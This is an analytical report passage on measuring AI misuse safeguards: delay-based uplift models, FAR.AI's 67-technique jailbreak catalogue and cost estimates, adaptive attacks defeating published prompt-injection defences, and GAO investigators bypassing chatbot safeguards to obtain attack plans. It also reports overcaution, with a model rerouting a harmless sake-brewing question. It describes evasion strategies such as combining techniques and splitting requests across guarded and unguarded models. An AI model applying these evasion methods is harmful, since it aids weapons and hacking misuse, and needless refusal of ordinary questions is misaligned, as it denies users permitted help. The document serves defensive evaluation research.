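p_guarded(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r ÷ Q)

In this rule, *r* is the number of requests the attacker has made so far and *Q* is the number he would make per day with an unguarded model, so r ÷ Q is the time he would have needed without safeguards. E(r), taken from the testers' curves, is the total time he has spent evading safeguards to get those *r* answers. An attacker with 50 answers is as close to success as he would be with 50 answers from an unguarded model, but he reached that point E(50) days later.

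### A worked example

The figures in this example don't come from any study. Suppose attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 days, so the share who last at least *t* days is e^(−t ÷ 40). An attacker then has about a 2.5% chance of giving up in the next day, however long he has been trying. Suppose also that success takes 120 days of work without AI, or 60 days with an unguarded model that must answer 100 requests during that time.

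| Situation | Days needed | Successes per 100 attempts | Cut in total risk | Cut in added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 | 5.0 | | |
| Unguarded AI | 60 | 22.3 | | |
| Each request costs 0.2 days to get past the safeguards | 80 | 13.5 | 39% | 51% |
| One universal jailbreak costs a day, then works on every request | 61 | 21.8 | 2% | 3% |

A tester who reported only the time to the first harmful answer would rank these two sets of safeguards in the wrong order. Getting that answer takes 0.2 days with the first set and one day with the second, so the second looks five times as strong, but it removes about a sixteenth as much added risk. Delay protects much better when the attacker faces it again with every request. Bans and fast repairs matter so much in the proposal because they can turn a one-off delay into a repeated one.

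The same distinction matters when reading the best-known measurements of bypass time. AISI reported that the time experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a co-author of the safety case, describes a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement", which is true of the search time.

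In the worked example, safeguards reduce the added risk by less than 0.1% if a universal jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, and by just under 3% if it takes seven hours. The real effect could be much larger, because a novice might need far longer than an expert and might have to start again after a ban or a patch. It could also be smaller if the novice can copy someone else's jailbreak.

In the example, the safeguards would have to add 60 days, or 0.6 days per request, to remove all of the added risk, because success would then take as long with the AI as without it. Any further delay achieves nothing, because a sensible attacker would stop using the AI. The shifting rule doesn't account for this. If the safeguards added 100 days, the rule would give 1.8 successes per 100 attempts, fewer than in a world without the AI. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore cap the delay at the point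 beyond which the attacker would do better without the AI.

The answer also depends heavily on how patience is distributed among attackers, not just on the average. Suppose the mean is still 40 days, but half of attackers give up after five days and the other half after 75. With the unguarded model, 50 in 100 succeed. If the safeguards raise the time needed from 60 days to 80, nobody succeeds, so the safeguards have removed all of the risk. Now suppose four in five attackers give up after ten days and the rest after 160. Twenty in 100 succeed with the unguarded model, with the guarded one and with no AI at all, so the safeguards have removed none of the risk. Clymer and colleagues would estimate the distribution by surveying experts on the threat. A later section considers whether experts can supply such numbers.

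### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk:

1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
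4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded model.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from any more.

The claim that AI matters only through time is hard to accept. A model that makes an attack look feasible may persuade more people to try. Suppose that in the worked example the unguarded model doubles the number of attempts from 100 to 200. Safeguards that add 20 days but put nobody off then cut added risk by 44%. If they also bring the number of attempts back to 100, they cut it by 78%. The original calculation gave 51%, so the error can go either way. (A later section reviews the evidence on whether delay deters people.)

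Treating a ban purely as lost time probably understates its value, since an attacker whom the developer reports to the police may not be able to continue. Safeguards can also make answers worse instead of delaying them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that most of the jailbreaks the company has found appear to degrade the model's abilities, sometimes substantially. The scores from 0 to 1 capture some of this, but an attacker with ten half-correct answers isn't necessarily as well off as one with five correct ones, because a single wrong step could ruin the whole project.

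Attackers are not independent when they share what they find. The effort curves describe testers who mostly look for their own way past the safeguards, although Clymer and colleagues do let them search the internet and black markets. If a fifth of the attackers in the example learn of a universal jailbreak that takes them one day to use, and the rest still spend effort on each request, the safeguards cut added risk by 41% instead of 51%. The average is the same if the jailbreak reaches every attacker but in only one year out of five, though the harm is then concentrated in that year. A government planning for emergencies would want to know which of the two patterns to expect.

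Attackers can also change what they ask for. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that someone can get significant help from a guarded model through requests that look innocuous, while using a weaker model without safeguards for the rest. In the worked example, suppose the 20 days of delay are spread unevenly, with 80 of the requests adding 0.05 days each and the other 20 adding 0.8 days each. An attacker who can find those 20 answers elsewhere with five days' extra work is delayed nine days instead of 20, and the cut in added risk drops to 26%. The test covers part of this problem, because testers may word their requests however they like. But they have to get the answers they submit from the assistant, so the curve doesn't show how much time an attacker could save by going elsewhere.

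### What happens when the safeguards suddenly fail

A cost curve describes the safeguards on the day of the test. After release, far more people look for weaknesses, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak. Under the proposal, the testers therefore continue for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to respond by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

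To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Novices start their projects at random times. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and move faster. The researchers repeat the simulation many times and record how the yearly rate of harm changes. In the published example, the rate takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer's one-month response is fast enough.

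The lag exists because the attack takes a long time even with full help from the AI. Its length also depends on how far below the threshold the risk was initially. In the worked example, if 100 attempts start each year and each request takes 0.2 days, 13.5 attempts succeed each year. When a free universal jailbreak appears, attackers already at work get through their remaining requests a third faster, so the rate of successes jumps at once to about 18 a year and keeps climbing. If the threshold were 20 a year, the rate would cross it after 12 days, and a developer who took a month to respond would be too late.

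The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That seems optimistic if the news is public.

Clymer and colleagues accept that the method suits some threats poorly. If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month is too slow, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also say that a safety case is difficult to justify where a few requests are enough to do significant harm, because delaying each request then adds little total delay. This is a serious limitation for hacking. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the model did most of the work, and an attacker with an AI agent like that may need to give it only a few instructions. The method is also harder to apply to threats with many different routes, because no list of requests is likely to represent them all. It is much better suited to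 a long scientific project, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

### Weak inputs and cautious choices

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and advise caution about any conclusion that depends on its details. The testers' hours are its best-measured input, but turning them into an estimate of risk requires the two success curves, which are much harder to get.

Red-team reports could help estimate p_none, the success curve without AI, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that they rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Controlled trials include one, because they compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that these trials' results are sensitive to who takes part, how long the trial lasts and which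 tasks the researchers choose.

One of Anthropic's trials shows how much such evidence differs from a success curve. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Yet every participant's plan contained critical failures. The trial measured the quality of a written plan after two days, whereas the uplift model requires the chance of real success after 30, 60 or 120 days of work. Anthropic says it is hard to translate such results into how much the model would help someone with a project lasting months.

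With inputs this uncertain, Clymer and colleagues make cautious choices throughout. This works well for showing that risk stays below a threshold, which is their purpose, but less well for finding out how much risk a safeguard removes. Suppose expert testers need 20 days to get past the safeguards for all 100 requests and a typical novice would need 200 days. The calculation gives a 51% cut in added risk, when in fact the novice would give up on the AI and the cut would be 100%. The calculation could also rank two safeguards in the wrong order if experts find one of them easy and novices find both hard. Clymer and colleagues also note that evaluations that are too cautious may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

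### What developers have published since

The developer in the safety case still appears to be hypothetical, judging by what AISI and Anthropic have made public. None of the posts listed on AISI's blog since then, up to late October 2026, announces an uplift-model estimate for a real system.

Anthropic's February report uses fairly similar reasoning. The company expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly, or that makes the answers worse, would be of limited use. It had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. In February it said it knew of none that had become public in more than six months. It had found some privately, through its bounty programme and outside testers, and these took longer to fix than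 it had hoped.

These are the inputs for estimating how long an attack would take, but Anthropic doesn't combine them into an estimate. The public version of the report gives no hours per request and no distribution of attackers' patience, and it describes the risk in words, as "very low but not negligible". The bounty programme, which averages more than 100 active hackers a month, could presumably provide the hours per request. But its participants work on only eight questions, so Anthropic would still have to show that these represent the whole path to a weapon.

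Much of the argument depends on the sixth assumption on Clymer's list, that attackers need help continuously. Suppose that in the worked example a free universal jailbreak is available on one day in five. An attacker who needed fresh answers on each of 60 days would take about 300 days, so he would be better off without the AI, and the safeguards would have removed all the added risk. An attacker who could ask everything in one day would lose only the time spent waiting. A wait of five days would cut the added risk by 15%, and a wait of ten days would cut it by 28%.

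Anthropic thinks sustained help is far more useful than a single session to someone with months to spend, but concedes it can't be confident how much a single session might help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is probably the greater danger, but objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which a single conversation could solve. A trial could test this by giving some participants the AI for one day and others for the whole project. This is probably one of the easier disputed inputs to investigate.

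Anthropic published a second report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026. Its contents list shows a chapter on misaligned AI built from numbered claims and sub-claims, much like a safety case. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the treatment of chemical and biological weapons as less formal.

In that part, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make a novel weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would give the overall range that thezvi reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. This is an attack path with expert estimates at each step, but none of them measures how long safeguards delay an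 attacker, so the calculation can't show what would change if Anthropic made its filters take twice as long to get past.

The August report also disclosed a failure that measuring how long safeguards hold attackers up would not have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors. About 50,000 people were involved, by thezvi's account, and the cause was a label that marked their conversations as internal use. These contractors needed no time to get past the classifiers, however long testers had taken. A safety case can address this kind of problem because it includes the claims that the safeguards tested match those in use and that they stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support those claims with expert assessments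 and the developer's own commitments.

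## The case for checking coverage against a list of known attacks

Attack-path models and safety cases both estimate expected harm from numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how many people attempt an attack and how long they persist. Some researchers therefore propose a more modest approach, in which they would list known attacks, check that each has a defence, and set a minimum standard for every leading model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) concede that deciding how secure a model needs to be is complex and that a full safety case requires deep risk modelling. They argue that setting a minimum is much more straightforward, and that a developer should at least use the defences its competitors already run against attacks that anyone can find.

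A developer can check for a defence against each known attack without knowing how many would-be attackers there are or what they do after a refusal. However, the check doesn't measure risk, so a developer who closes a gap knows that an attack has stopped working, but not how much harm that prevents.

### Mapping attacks to safeguards

The method comes from computer security. A coverage map is a table with a row for each attack technique, a column for each safeguard, and a tick wherever the safeguard should stop the technique. An empty row is a gap, and a row with one tick means that defence against that technique depends entirely on one safeguard. A safeguard may add little if every technique it addresses is also ticked for another safeguard.

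For hacking, the rows usually come from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Murray and colleagues used for the steps in their model. It lists many specific techniques that investigators have seen in real attacks, grouped under 14 tactics. The columns come from catalogues of controls, or protective measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes one for federal agencies, and a research centre linked to MITRE has matched that catalogue's controls to ATT&CK techniques. A security team can use the resulting table to see which known techniques its own controls don't cover.

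For AI misuse, the list of safeguards is further along than the list of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists 21 measures against the use of AI to make biological weapons. Fifteen are technical measures that limit what the model knows, shape how it responds, detect and interrupt misuse, or control who gets access. The other six are measures elsewhere in society that developers can only help with. The Forum describes how each measure would apply to biology and where it falls short.

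The Forum also notes how established each technical measure is. Only two, refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, appeared in the safety frameworks of all its member companies in July 2025. Seven more appeared in at least one framework. The remaining six, including identity checks on users, were experimental or proposed.

This is only half of a coverage map, because it lists measures but no attacks. It also leaves out measures that protect the safeguards themselves from jailbreaks, and it doesn't rank measures by effectiveness, which the Forum considers an open research question. The stages on the path to a weapon could serve as the missing rows, with a tick for each measure that applies at that stage. Screening by companies that sell custom-made DNA, for instance, would get a tick at a stage that no chatbot filter can reach. But when the Forum wrote, the law didn't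 require this screening and some companies didn't do it, so it's unclear how much protection it would provide.

### What a tick is worth

A tick may mean that a safeguard exists on paper, that someone has switched it on, or that it works when people attack it. The table below is an invented example with ten techniques for misusing an AI model. The second column gives the share of last year's attacks that used each technique.

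| Technique | Share of attacks | Safeguard on paper | Switched on | Works under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 15% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | 8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F | 6% | Yes | Yes | No |
| G | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H | 3% | Yes | No | No |
| I | 2% | Yes | No | No |
| J | 2% | No | No | No |

On paper, nine of the ten techniques have a safeguard, so coverage is 90%. But two of those safeguards aren't running, which lowers coverage to 70%, and two more fail when testers attack them, which lowers it to 50%. Developers do sometimes fail to run a safeguard they have documented. Anthropic's classifiers weren't running on its contractors' conversations, but a coverage map based on the company's documents would have counted them.

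Even if all nine safeguards worked perfectly, an attacker who could use any of the ten techniques would use J and succeed as often as if the model had no safeguards.

Most attackers presumably don't know in advance which technique will work, so they have to search. If they try the ten in random order, they need 1.8 tries on average when five techniques work and 5.5 when only one does. Raising real coverage from 50% to 90% therefore triples the average number of tries. This is useful if each try takes time or risks a ban, but it helps very little if tries are quick and safe or someone has published a technique that works.

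Weighting each technique by how often attackers use it gives a better picture of current harm. In the example, the working safeguards cover only half of the techniques but 77% of last year's attacks, because they stop the most popular techniques. The weights also help a small team decide what to work on next. Repairing the safeguard against D would raise weighted coverage by ten percentage points, while building one against J would raise it by two.

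The weights change once attackers adapt. Suppose there are 100 attackers a year, and 40 of the 77 who fail switch to J. The next year J accounts for 42% of attacks, and weighted coverage drops from 77% to 37%, although every safeguard works as well as before. J is now the most urgent gap. The data behind the weights may also get worse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that refusing malicious requests outright may lead attackers to vary their methods and make misuse less visible. Weighting by frequency probably works best for high-volume crime, where many attackers reuse the same methods and leave plenty of records, and worst for rare attacks by determined people.

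An alternative is to weight techniques by how dangerous they are. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Weights based on capability and scope should be steadier because they don't depend on what attackers did last year. Ease of deployment could still change suddenly if someone released a ready-made version.

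### FAR.AI's catalogue of 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI filled in the missing entries for jailbreaks, then tested whether leading models' safeguards work against them. They collected 67 techniques from published research, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 modify it or follow it up. The researchers rewrote most of the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording in circulation, so a developer can't cover a technique in the catalogue by blocking one piece of text.

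Checking each technique separately would still have missed most of the danger. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that almost none of the techniques works alone. Attackers succeed by combining them, and the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. That is too many to test, so Timm and colleagues took samples. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

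To test the combinations, the researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use. The other half are less technical and make the harmful purpose obvious. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical question, and they agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary work.

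An AI model graded every answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass on all three. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. If it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72, they counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

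They tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Requests answered with no jailbreak, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
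| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The second column shows why testing under attack matters. Timm and colleagues put each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak and counted the request as answered if even one reply was harmful. By that measure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But nearly half of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, while none were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

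Coverage also varied by domain within the same model. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, although Gemini and Grok were vulnerable in all the other domains. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before they reached Gemini, but less than 3% of those in any other domain. Google evidently had a working safeguard but had barely applied it outside biology. Gleave says this is partly because developers all started with biology, and partly because dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones in that domain. Defences other than blocking requests in advance can also work. OpenAI's service rarely blocked requests about chemistry, and GPT-5.6 Sol still withstood every attack.

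The clean result for biology is less certain than it looks because the AI grader missed many successful jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgments of 600 answers, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the same test found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in an older model, Grok 4.3. But some universal jailbreaks that work in practice may well have gone uncounted.

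No one checked whether the harmful answers were correct, either. An ETH Zurich study found that jailbreaking could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but Anthropic researchers later found that this loss almost disappears in newer models. Timm and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less accurate.

### The Minimal Standard

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, meaning that no known or easily discovered version of the catalogued jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 do not meet the standard.

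The standard is designed only to identify inadequate safeguards. Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets it may still be insecure, because the catalogue is incomplete, but that a model that fails it is certainly behind the state of the art, since competitors already block the same attacks with publicly described methods. This seems right, and it is the main strength of the approach. The results for Claude and GPT show that the standard is achievable, so a company that misses it can't blame the limits of current science. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models need closer testing.

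A floor based on common practice has weaknesses. If every developer neglected a type of attack, there would be no competitor's defence to show that better protection was possible. Developers can also tune their safeguards to a fixed list of attacks, which makes later results overstate their security. And a model that refused every request would pass, because the test includes no harmless ones. Gleave says he encountered similar overcaution when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model.

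Some newer tests measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on how well they balance the two. The index also tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques. If a minimum standard also limited wrongful refusals, developers would find it harder to meet by blocking whole subjects.

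### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,700 in total on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten that are variations on one idea don't give him ten separate chances. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who works through the combinations in random order. He tries each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on up to 103 requests to be reasonably sure that it is universal. He stops at the first one that passes. His expected cost is roughly:

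cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1 ÷ u) × r

Here *c* is the price of one request, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first check, *u* is the share that pass both, and *r*, which is at least 1, corrects for similarity among successful jailbreaks. If a request costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, 2% pass both, and *r* is 1.5, the attacker expects to spend about $26.

For the real models, this method estimates a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The estimates depend on how the attacker works. If he skips the first check and tests every combination in full, the cost rises to $719–954 for Grok and $1,900–6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found the same order of models under every setting they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

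The $14,000 figure is calculated differently. If no combination passes, *u* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers instead use a standard statistical rule. When a search finds nothing, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate would have produced no more than about three successes on average. Entering three successes gives a minimum cost of $14,200, which they report wherever the search failed, including biology for Gemini and Grok. This minimum mainly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, since a longer search that also found nothing would have given a higher figure. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could differ greatly in strength without the test showing it.

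FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. This is true of the gap between Grok's $58 and the $14,200 minimum, but the gap for Gemini is about fiftyfold. The launch post also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. But according to the technical report, $58 bought, on average, a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

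All these amounts are the cost of finding a bypass with one particular toolkit. They include only the price of using the models, not the work of building the toolkit, the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that they are not market prices. Timm and colleagues add that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures show only which models are harder to break.

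The amounts are not estimates of risk either. Finding a universal jailbreak is a one-off cost, and in the worked example on delay, a one-off cost removed very little of the added risk. For someone planning a project that takes months, the difference between $58 and $278 hardly matters, but a cost of $14,200 might. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case have less than $30,000, so it would take nearly half their budget unless they copied someone else's jailbreak or turned to a weaker model.

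### Skilled attackers and newer models

FAR.AI's cost figures assume an attacker who searches at random for combinations of techniques that work. When an expert guided the search, the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did best in the same domains as the random search, which suggests that a cheap automated test can find a model's weak areas even though it understates how weak they are. This evidence comes from one expert and two models, and both searches used the same 67 techniques.

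The test also excludes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly revises the attack based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because they cost too much to run at this scale, but say they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how those models would hold up against a skilled and persistent attacker. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

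The first version of the leaderboard leaves out open-weight models because FAR.AI is still working out a fair standard for them. Gleave says his group tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. A minimum standard that covers only closed models excludes the models that are easiest to misuse.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, and two of the four companies have since launched successors to the models it tested in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often jailbreak attempts succeed against both successors. In November 2026, attempts on Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have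 a 44% chance of getting help with chemical weapons at least once from Gemini 4 Neon, and a 13% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so we can't tell from these rates whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found in July.

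## The case that partial safeguards create false confidence

Critics of partial safeguards accept that filters stop some people. They worry that those in charge, particularly at AI companies and government departments, will treat an incomplete safeguard as a complete one and make decisions that can do more harm than the safeguard prevents. For example, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have zero universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and someone who looks only at that result might conclude that nobody can misuse them.

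The complaint contains four claims that need separate answers. First, tests against fixed attacks make safeguards look better than they are. Second, average results hide the route where safeguards are weakest. Third, developers treat a safeguard that looks good as a reason to release a more dangerous model. Fourth, work on filters displaces sturdier measures, such as controls on weapons materials.

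### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

The evidence for the claim about tests goes back the furthest. In the 2010s researchers discovered that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier misread it, and others began publishing defences. Attackers usually find these changes by using the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output responds to small changes in its input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on disrupting the gradient. These seven looked strong because standard attacks failed against them, but attacks designed to work around the disruption could still get through.

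Athalye and colleagues also described warning signs of the problem, and other researchers then began to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't fit every case, so a weak defence can pass the checklist and give researchers false confidence.

The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For most of them, the inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, the kind that FAR.AI's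 test left out, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
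| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON failed 76% of the time, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, and as little as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Those figures would have badly misled anyone who used them to choose a defence.

These results are weaker evidence about misuse than they appear in the table. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against users who want harmful answers. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that someone else's AI system reads. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how hard it would be. A 96% success rate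 therefore doesn't measure how much effort a bypass takes or how many real attackers would make that effort.

Suppose a safeguard lets through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones, as MetaSecAlign did, and that one attacker in ten adapts. Then 11.4% of attacks succeed overall. That is nearly six times the rate in the fixed test, so the critics are right that the test is misleading. But the safeguard still stops almost 89% of attacks, so removing it would make matters worse. The safeguard would lose most of its value if the attackers who adapt shared their methods with the rest.

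Nasr and colleagues don't recommend removing such measures either. They call detectors "useful—but limited", since detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, and they direct their criticism at how people test defences. They think no experiment can prove that a defence is robust, and that the most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. That standard would change what developers publish, but wouldn't require them to give up any safeguards they use.

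AISI's testers have broken every model they tried, but the time they needed to find an attack rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though they broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public. Davies attributes the increase to developers' effort and investment, not simply to smarter models. A developer who had concluded from the testers' record that filters were pointless would have had no reason to make that effort.

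### The weakest route

An accurate average can create false confidence if it hides the chance that at least one attacker will succeed. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated attack with participants in an online competition that had more than 500 entrants. On the same selection of defences and scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A group can do this even if most of its members fail. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of beating a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.3%. A developer could truthfully report that 99% of testers failed, even though the others had found a jailbreak that anyone could copy.

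Averages also hide differences between subject areas. The stricter protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025, called AI Safety Level 3, covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But people who plan violence often choose simpler means. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

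The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested AI models on attacks of this simpler kind in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, covers the four most-used platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, then posed as ordinary users and asked for help.

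Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours, and GAO judged all four plans viable. In every test, the investigators triggered the platform's safeguards, which included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but got past them with common techniques. GAO said the information wasn't new, but the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and found mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have hidden the targets in another. Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings but doesn't dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content.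 Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. All four companies said they had since improved their safeguards.

GAO's findings are strong evidence that a safeguard can react without stopping anyone. A company that counted refusals would have recorded several successes in each test, even though the investigator still left with a plan. But the tests don't measure how much risk the safeguards removed. GAO made no comparison with unguarded models, so nobody knows whether the safeguards delayed the investigators by ten minutes or ten hours. The investigators were under orders to persist, so the tests also don't measure how many real users give up after a refusal. Nobody carried out an attack, so it is unclear how much the plans would have helped someone who still had to obtain the materials and avoid arrest. A suspended account could also lead the police to a real plotter, a risk the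 federal investigators didn't face.

The sample was also small, with only one test on each platform, and GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. Even if each test had only a 47% chance of success, four in a row would succeed about one time in 20. This hardly matters to a determined attacker, who can try again, but the results can't support a ranking of the companies or a precise failure rate.

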